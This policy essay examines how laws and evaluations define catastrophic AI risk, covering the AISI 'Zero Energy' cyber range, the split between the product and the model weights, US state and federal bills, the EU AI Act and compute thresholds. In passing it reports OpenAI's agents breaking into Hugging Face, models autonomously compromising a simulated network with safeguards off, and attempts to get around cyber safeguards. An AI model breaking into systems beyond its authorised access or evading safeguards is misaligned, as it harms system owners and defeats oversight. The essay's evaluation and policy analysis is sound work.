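The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of an imaginary company doing sensitive commercial research. It had stronger defences than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak route deliberately left for models to find. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved it in every completed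 run, with their cyber safeguards off and no human help.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Once two models reached 100 per cent, the success rate was of little further use for comparing them. A model that succeeds 95 per cent of the time will complete 12 runs in a row slightly more than half the time, so 12 runs often can't distinguish it from one that never fails. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed over 60 per cent less time and money than GPT-6 Astra. Measures of effort can still distinguish models when success rates no longer do, which is a good reason to report them from the start.

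Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had planned. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network. No security team was watching for intruders, so the runs provide no evidence about whether the models could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems.

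AISI nevertheless concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. It cited the part of that threshold that covers devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal. The setup error weakens the claim that the models worked from start to finish, because they may have skipped some of the work of getting in. It weakens the rest much less, because AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Real attackers also have other ways to get a first foothold, such as stolen passwords.

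AISI plans to separate the two problems in the next version of its test by starting some runs outside the network and others inside. It described the current results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and said GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

### One model, two products

AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that ordinary customers can't use. OpenAI added tighter safeguards before releasing the model to the public, and keeps a more permissive version for approved security specialists. Anthropic makes a similar division and gives the two versions different names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply through a verification programme to use Mythos for security or biomedical work.

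A capacity test could assess a model's weights, the product or the access terms, and the result depends on which it assesses. Mythos and Fable have the same weights, so testing those wouldn't distinguish them. Mythos is more dangerous as a product because it will help with more requests. Fable might be the greater concern in terms of access, since an attacker only needs an account.

The safeguards can also change a product's measured ability on harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) discusses the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which also shared their weights. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of ordinary computer tasks, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. When the safeguards intervene, they can pass the conversation to a weaker fallback model. In Anthropic's attack tests, every successful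 attack came while the fallback model was running. Testing the product therefore requires testing more than one set of weights.

A product test is the right way to predict what today's customers can do, but it is a poor basis for a capability threshold, because safeguards sometimes fail and companies can change them overnight. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with this large improvement, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to suspicious ones.

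Access terms have even less to do with capability. If the maker of the Heron 1 sold it only to licensed farmers, the drone could still carry the same load. Licensing might prevent most attacks, and it resembles the checks on users' purposes that the OPCW's advisers suggested for chemistry tools. But it wouldn't stop a dishonest farmer or someone who stole the drone.

A company should therefore assess the weights when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, and count the product and access terms as safeguards when deciding whether to release it. OpenAI already does roughly this, since it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and released it with restrictions. If it had rated only the restricted product, it could have avoided the Critical label, along with the duty to protect the weights from theft.

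The main objection is that adaptability depends on who has the weights. A stranger can retrain gpt-oss at home but would have to steal Mythos first, so if both needed the same amount of retraining, gpt-oss would be a much more immediate threat. Testers could address this by reporting both the effort needed by someone who has the weights and the effort needed by someone who has only an account. The two figures would be the same for gpt-oss but should be far apart for Fable, where the difference would measure how much effort Anthropic's safeguards and security add.

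That difference may not protect anyone for long. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that models with downloadable weights trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months in hacking. It later measured a smaller gap, but left open whether such models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, anyone will be able to download a model with comparable ability within months, without applying to a verification programme.

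## How AI laws list catastrophic harms and leave room for others

In August 2024 California's legislature passed an AI bill with an open clause much like the one from 1948. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models guard against four kinds of "critical harm", which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) prints in full:

- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon that the model helped someone create or use
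- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model carries out or gives precise instructions for
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly to the way it picked out models by size and cost, not to the open clause. Even so, the American laws that followed left the clause out.

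### "Comparable severity" and the 1948 wording

| | 1948 definition | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| What the list contains | Weapons | Harms |
| What the open clause adds | Weapons developed after August 1948 | Any other grave harm to public safety and security |
| What to compare it with | The atomic bomb or another listed weapon | The listed harms |
| Who would apply it | Nobody in particular | The developer, then auditors, the attorney general and the courts |

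SB 1047 listed harmful outcomes rather than weapons. A model only had to cause or "materially enable" one of those harms, so no one had to show that the model itself was a weapon.

The bill's definition also included harms from modified copies of a model, such as one that somebody had trained further or combined with other software, and it required developers to explain how their tests dealt with such changes. SB 1047 restored much of the meaning of "adaptable", a word the 1948 commission had dropped.

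SB 1047 also lacked the 1948 clause's limit to future inventions. If a model helped someone cause a familiar kind of disaster, such as a flood from a broken dam, the harm could count under the bill.

The comparison was still vague. The bill gave a figure for damage but never defined "mass casualties", and it is unclear whether a purely financial disaster such as a banking collapse would have counted as a harm to "public safety and security". Someone would have had to answer these questions, though, because the bill required developers to assess each model before release and withhold it if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked the company's compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed a statement for the attorney general. Counting a danger under this clause could therefore have stopped a product launch, whereas the 1948 clause would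 have changed very little for any weapon it covered.

### Closed lists in California and New York

Newsom signed a more modest law, SB 53, in September 2025. It mostly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. As AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows, the law replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

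- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53's list has no fourth item for comparable harms. Under the statute, a danger must be both large enough and of a listed kind, as a weapon had to be under the Pentagon's 2009 definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* mistakenly presents the death toll as one of four alternatives. On that reading, any risk to 50 people would count, whatever the model did.

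The casualty threshold is fairly low because it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The Tokyo subway attack of 1995 killed only 13 people, but it badly injured about 50 others, so it would probably meet the threshold. The anthrax letters of 2001 would not, since they infected only 22 people. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft set the threshold at 100, so the legislature widened the definition by lowering it.

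The final wording narrowed the definition elsewhere. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If a poisoner used a model's advice to make a nerve agent and attacked 12 people in each of ten towns over a year, the draft would have counted all 120 victims as part of one scheme. Under the final wording, each attack is probably a separate incident and too small to count.

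The treatment of hacking may matter more than the missing open clause. SB 1047 covered a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack on a power grid arguably falls outside the definition if a criminal directs the model through each step. A court might decide that a criminal's direction doesn't count as meaningful oversight, but the text doesn't make that clear.

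SB 53 also tightened one exclusion. Neither bill counts harm from information that people could get elsewhere. Under SB 1047, the other source couldn't be a model the bill covered, which meant only the largest models and their modified copies. Under SB 53, it can't be any foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one). A company therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot already gives the same answer, even if the rival's model is much smaller. This prevents the gradual build-up of risk that OpenAI and Google DeepMind try to avoid with their fixed baselines.

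To keep up with technology, the law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine which companies the state regulates. The department doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk," so the list of harms will stay the same unless the legislature chooses to reopen it.

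New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same definition, but it originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The harm had to involve CBRN weapons or autonomous conduct by the model, and it had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That last condition was strict, because few people would call a 5 per cent chance of helping with a mass poisoning probable, even though it is foreseeable and material.

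Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". This broadened New York's definition by lowering the toll and the standard of likelihood it requires and by adding an item on models that evade control. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that a new state office can also make rules to implement the Act. The office could perhaps clarify what "expert-level" means, but it would be on weak legal ground if it added a kind of harm that the legislature had left out.

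### The federal bills of 2026

Congress has passed no equivalent law. The main bill before it is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk has the same figures and nearly the same three items as California's, and neither has an open clause.

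The sponsors did add "cyber" weapons to the item on CBRN weapons, which partly closes the gap for human hackers, though the bill doesn't define a cyber weapon. They also replaced "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available". The test now depends on whether the model makes a difference instead of how skilled it is, which is probably better. But if a rival's free model gives the same advice, a developer could argue that the help is publicly available. Under another paragraph, information that is available only from other foundation models is disregarded, so a court would have to reconcile the two provisions.

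The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, defines incidents more broadly than risks. It counts any loss of control as an incident, while California's law counts one as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so California's loss-of-control item would not cover the break-in, but the federal one probably would. For incidents, the bill's drafters used a general description without a numerical threshold, which lets officials learn from small failures before a large one.

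For the largest developers, licensed private verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. They would count benefits of any kind, from better medicine to cheaper software, but only harms that come from the three listed kinds of conduct. They would not weigh other dangers, even well-documented ones.

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks the bill can keep up with AI because it relies on these verifiers instead of fixed technical standards. He has a good point about methods, since a verifier can adopt a new test without waiting for Congress. But a verifier can't add new harms, because it has to use the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for which models and companies it covers, but not add harms.

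In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended following California's definition of catastrophic risk but concentrating on four "enumerated" risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It chose these because it considered them severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. It left out chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, which are all on California's list. Anthropic expected that the set of risks "may need to be adjusted over time".

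In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Critics thought this threshold was too high. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had taken it directly from Californian law, and conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes that reply and agrees with the critics, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

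A possible Senate bill might be narrower still. Semafor reported that Senator Ted Cruz, in a post on X, described a draft he was writing with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune as covering "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That would leave out even cyberattacks, although the draft is unpublished and the post is weak evidence of what it contains. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on the bill had stalled by late September.

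### Europe's general definition and its four named risks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk in general terms, as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The definition does not list weapons or crimes or specify a death toll. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk.

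A definition this broad gives a company little idea of what to test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks the model could pose to health, safety, rights or society, and decide which of them are systemic. The Code suggests areas to consider, including major accidents, critical infrastructure, mental health, the environment and concentrations of power.

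This is close to how the chemical weapons treaty works. The Act contains the general rule, and the Code lists the dangers that signatories must always consider. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, still has to comply with the Act's general rule. The EU's open clause is also broader than SB 1047's was. It can cover risks that are less severe than the four named ones or that build up slowly, so a model that damaged the mental health of millions of teenagers might qualify.

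The weakness of this approach is that developers themselves search for further risks. If a company decides that a fifth risk is systemic, it has to develop scenarios for it, test for it and set a limit on how much of it is acceptable, so it has a commercial reason to conclude that there are only four. No developer appears to have publicly reported finding another systemic risk this way. OpenAI's 2026 compliance framework names the same four risks as the Code.

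That is weak evidence of drift, because companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and only have to publish summaries when doing so would help assess or reduce the risks. The Commission also couldn't enforce these duties until August 2026. A better sign would be whether the AI Office ever tells a company that its search missed something.

### A dam under four sets of rules

Suppose a company's testers find that its new model can use drawings and satellite photographs of an earth dam to tell someone with a hired excavator where to cut. The flood could kill 2,000 people in the valley below. The table compares this with two versions in which the attacker hacks the controls that open the dam's gates.

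| | A person digs, on the model's advice | A person hacks the controls, with step-by-step help | The model hacks the controls by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | In, through the open clause | In, by name | In, by name |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Out | Arguably out | In, by name |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Out | In, if this is help with a "cyber weapon" | In, by name |
| EU AI Act and Code | In, if the company's search identifies it | In, by name | In, by name |

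The number of deaths is the same in every column. The columns differ in how the water gets out and who is in charge, which makes no difference to the people in the valley.

In the version with the digger, SB 1047 would have required the company to hold back the model until its safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. If the company released it anyway, the attorney general could have gone to court. The company's best defence would have been the exclusion for public information, if engineering textbooks already explained the method clearly enough for an ordinary person to follow.

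The catastrophic-risk rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act wouldn't require anyone to do anything about the digger before release. The company could choose to describe the danger in its safety framework, and it would probably try to fix it. After a flood, the victims could still sue under ordinary liability law.

The FRONTIER Act would produce the same result. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. The Secretary couldn't use this procedure for the dam, because it isn't a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. An official would need some other power to stop the model, and the bill's requirements for written findings, time limits and hearings wouldn't apply.

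In Europe the developer would have to assess the danger, reduce it and report it to the AI Office, and if it didn't, the Commission could order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The risk can spread at scale because the model would give the same advice to anyone with an account, about any dam of the same type. That holds even if, as the developer might object, a flood in one valley doesn't affect the whole EU market.

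### Why the American clause disappeared

The instructions for the annual review are the best evidence of what California's legislators wanted from a definition. The Department of Technology must aim for wording that is simple to apply, lets a company know early whether the law covers it, and lets outsiders check the answer. These instructions concern the definitions of models and developers, but a clause about "comparable severity" would meet all three aims poorly. The legislators may also have cut the clause because they wanted a less ambitious bill after the veto, but that would be a slightly odd reason, since an open clause is much less threatening in a disclosure law than in one that can keep a model off the market.

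Elsewhere the main reason seems to be copying. New York amended its Act to match California's, and Cimino gave the same explanation for Anthropic's threshold. The FRONTIER Act repeats phrases from SB 53. Shared wording is useful because a company can write one report for several governments, but it also means these texts can't be counted as separate judgements that three kinds of conduct are enough.

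### Closed lists or open ones?

Companies can fairly expect to know what a law covers before they are punished under it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that broke an emergency order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Those penalties would be harsh for a developer that misjudged what is "comparable" to a nerve-gas attack.

Vague terms can also stop a law from working. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on the phrase "severe risk" without defining it. The institute cited a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, under which the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. However, it noted that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or even CBRN capability. Even with a closed list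 of harms, therefore, a developer can be sure that biological weapons are covered and still not know whether its model's help is "expert-level".

Anthropic's framework gives more weight to the danger of granting officials too much discretion. Under one of its options, an agency could not act on its own assessment of risk, only on specific violations such as a missing report or an outside evaluation that found a significant risk in one of the four categories. A government that could call anything a catastrophic risk might use that power against a company it disliked. The worry is reasonable, given that the White House stretched "weapons of mass destruction" to include fentanyl. But a closed list restrains officials only when they act under that law. Mowshowitz argued that the government had already shown, with Anthropic's model Fable 5, that it would act first and argue later, in a "terrible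 ad hoc fashion".

The case for an open clause is that nobody can list the harms of a technology that changes every few months, and legislatures are slow to add new ones. New York's amended Act will take effect more than a year after Hochul signed the original. The problem would be worse if Congress also stopped the states from acting, as both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would do for laws like SB 53. (A state might argue that it could still legislate about dams, because they fall outside the federal definition.)

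Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised Anthropic's draft bill for not letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so that only Congress could have strengthened the rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, it had argued that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology advances.

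Legislators couldn't solve this by deleting the list and keeping only the threshold of 50 people. If a model helped an engineer write faulty signalling software and two trains collided, the crash could easily exceed that threshold. Most people would see it as an ordinary safety failure for the railway's regulator to handle, and an AI law that covered every such accident would be hard to comply with. The list of conduct excludes these cases, though SB 1047's open clause might have covered some of them, because a rail disaster is a grave harm to public safety.

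A better compromise would apply the open clause only to some duties. If a law requires a company to look for unlisted dangers and report them, a mistaken report wastes some staff time. If it lets officials block a model over an unlisted danger, a mistake could cost the company billions of dollars and deprive millions of users of something harmless. The chemical weapons treaty does the reverse, but it has a purpose test that protects harmless uses, and an AI law would have no such test. With an open duty to report, the company in the example would have to tell a regulator about the dam before releasing the model. The regulator could then warn the dam's owner, even without the power to stop the release.

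## Training compute, company size and named models as substitutes for a capacity test

Legislators who list harms still have to decide which models and companies their laws apply to, and most have used numerical thresholds. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained a capacity test and a numerical threshold, but only the threshold ever determined what companies had to report.

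*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that exhibits, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. The phrase "could be easily modified" is close to the "adaptable" of 1945 but covers only easy modifications, and the order didn't explain what "easily" meant.

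The definition also required a model to have at least tens of billions of parameters, so a small model fell outside it however dangerous it was.

Biden's executive order required the commerce secretary to set technical conditions for which models companies had to report, and to update them regularly. Until the secretary did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that again used 10²⁶. It had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so the interim thresholds were the only ones that ever applied under the order.

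The capacity test had some effect, because companies above the compute threshold had to share the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities, but nobody had to check for those capabilities below it. Outside estimates suggest that the first publicly released models to exceed 10²⁶ operations appeared in early 2025, just after the order ended, so the threshold may have applied only to models that companies were still planning or training.

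Officials had good reasons to prefer training compute to a capability test. A company can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but can't test what someone could modify the model to do until the model exists. Definitions based on capability are also hard to compare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing definitions of intolerable AI risk as largely qualitative or based on capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found one fairly precise number in Anthropic's thresholds, for the speed of AI research, but no explanation of how the company would measure it. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) complained that European officials have to enforce the law using definitions that companies partly set for themselves, including what "frontier" means.

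### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For each token, the computer multiplies something by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

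Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company's model exceeds that threshold but is well below the 10²⁶ that Biden's order used and California's SB 53 now uses. It would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold. The example is plausible, since Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens.

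| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Evo 2, a model of DNA | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The second column matters because some models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total. Using that figure in the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

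The formula is also likely to underestimate the training compute of recent models. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and generating those attempts also takes computing power. The AI Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, and SB 53 expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company near a threshold can't rely on *N* and *D* alone.

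### What the training figure misses

Training compute barely changes when somebody adapts a model. *Deep Ignorance* found that protections added after the main training stopped working within 30 million tokens of further training. That would add 0.0002 per cent to the example model's training compute. The tested models were much smaller, so a large one might need more, but even a thousand times as much would add only 0.2 per cent. Replacing "could be easily modified" with a compute figure therefore excludes nearly everything the phrase was meant to cover.

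European officials also have to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. According to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission gave indicative criteria but no exhaustive method. The main criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than anyone needs to strip out its safeguards.

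Training compute also doesn't count the computation a model uses to reason through a problem. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the example model would use about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to write a million tokens. That is tiny compared with the training run, but it may determine whether the model succeeds. OpenAI's gpt-oss would need hundreds of attempts at each of the hardest hacking puzzles to solve most of them, and its training compute doesn't change with the number of attempts.

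Small specialised models are a further gap. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, report that Ukrainian forces are using models with only millions of parameters, on processors about 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's leading AI chips. They also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. If a model had ten million parameters, its developer would have to train it on about 170 quadrillion tokens to reach 10²⁵. (The formula is rougher for image models, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.)

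Attackers can also combine models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using general-purpose models with specialised ones could make it easier to create new threats and produce weapons. Each model could be below a compute threshold, and no threshold applies to the combination.

Biden's lower compute threshold for biological models was a sensible partial fix. Evo 2 would have exceeded it by a factor of about 22, although its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. But officials can set a special threshold only for a field they already worry about, so this approach turns the compute proxy into another list of known concerns.

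### Did compute displace the danger it stood for?

Gupta and Reddie think these gaps result from a larger mistake. Researchers had found that language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power. Officials liked compute because they could count chips and license their export. Gupta and Reddie say officials then went from treating compute as a bottleneck for advanced research to treating it as a measure of weapons risk. Because nobody had specified which uses of AI the controls were supposed to prevent, "the proxy of compute steadily became the objective".

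Their main evidence is the recent history of American export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that gave many countries quotas of computing power and restricted the export of some trained models. Within four months it announced it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that a dispute about security had turned into a negotiation about trade, because nobody had to show whether the change would make any particular misuse more or less likely.

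This is a fair description of how officials argued, but it doesn't prove that a better definition would have led to a different result. Executive Order 14110 named the harms it was meant to address, and Trump still revoked it on his first day back in office. He wanted less regulation of AI, and making a rule more precise doesn't make it harder for officials who want that to revoke it.

The military examples are also weaker than they look, because a law on general-purpose models was never likely to stop a navy from training its own target-recognition software. They do show that small models can be useful weapons, which matters for export controls. In hacking, the most worrying results of 2026 came from the largest developers' newest models. Training compute seems to be a reasonable guide to where that danger first appears, but it seems to be of little use in predicting where the danger then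 spreads.

#### An effects-based definition

Gupta and Reddie would replace compute with a definition of "AI weaponization". The definition covers intentionally using an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain a decisive advantage in conflict. It also covers a system that has the "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever its developer intended, and one that would "materially facilitate" those effects. The harmful use must be possible immediately or with "trivial modification", so the definition excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets.

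That exclusion is helpful because it gives an example on one side of the line. But the word "trivial" is less specific than the eight factors ATF uses to decide whether someone can "readily" convert a gun. It is unclear whether fitting a Heron 1 with a different load would be trivial if it took a mechanic an afternoon. It is also unclear whether the extra training OpenAI gave gpt-oss would count, since it required experts but no new model design.

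The rest of the definition is vaguer. It sets no minimum for harm, so read literally it could include a self-driving car that repeatedly hits cyclists or a chatbot that can write a cruel message. It gives no way to measure "decisive", and an army's route-planning software could materially facilitate an attack. The definition is also meant to exclude a large general-purpose model that is put to benign uses and cannot credibly be misused, but it is hard to think of a leading model in 2026 that fits.

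Gupta and Reddie would make the definition more specific with regularly updated tests. A chemical test, for example, would check whether a model can design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, since a model can answer questions about nerve agents without being able to do either. Each test would specify its data, measure of success, operating conditions and hardware. Gupta and Reddie propose that the tests be designed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, with researchers and civil society involved so that large companies couldn't define "security" to suit themselves.

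These tests would answer much of the objection about vagueness, but they don't set a score at which a model would count as weaponised. Officials would still have to choose one for biology and another for target recognition. The tests would then be a list of dangerous tasks that someone has to keep extending.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds often reply to critics that officials need a threshold only to decide which models to evaluate, which is how the Frontier Model Forum recommends using it. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and a thorough evaluation costs $1 million. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. If 20 models are above the threshold, testing only those would cost $20 million, and the developer of a harmless model among them would have to pay for an evaluation and accept some delay.

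The remaining 980 models are the problem, so a good filter needs another way to include models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent experts. It can consider the model's test results, training data and number of users. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't have the capabilities the law is meant to cover.

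Gupta and Reddie would also need a filter to decide which developers their proposal covers. They want anyone seeking to deploy or export "advanced capabilities" to show that these don't materially increase risk. They accept compute thresholds as "downstream instruments", which officials would update after measuring what different combinations of data, algorithms and hardware can do. They therefore object mostly to setting a threshold before taking those measurements and then not updating it.

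People can also turn a filter into a definition when they summarise it. The AI Act's recitals (explanatory notes at the front of the law) gave a billion parameters as a sign that a model is general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). In July 2025 the Commission suggested 10²³ training operations instead, together with the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video. The two signs are close, because training a billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²² operations. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the Commission's criteria as indicative, but SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* reports that the guidance "defines" general-purpose models this way. A busy company lawyer would probably read the guidance as a definition too.

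Under California's SB 53, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model", regardless of what anyone discovers about it. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. He later signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure but imposes much lighter duties.

### A secret threshold for hacking

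Trump's own *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed in June 2026, went back to a capability test and contains no compute figure. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

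The order is evidence that capacity tests don't always give way to numerical thresholds. It will probably stay useful longer than the 10²⁶ threshold, since officials can replace a test that has become too easy. But its test covers only hacking, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

Secrecy creates a different problem, because developers can't look up the threshold. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order doesn't define its central term, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned of greater uncertainty over which models would qualify. It helps that developers can ask the government about a model they are still building. There is also a good reason for secrecy, because published tests would show foreign governments what the NSA considers useful and might enter models' training data.

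### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that the law should focus on large AI developers themselves, perhaps identified by how much they spend on AI research. Suppose a company trains ten models a year with 4 × 10²⁵ operations each. No model reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but together they use four times that amount, and the company applies the lessons from each model to the next. A spending test would cover the company even if it divided its work into smaller training runs.

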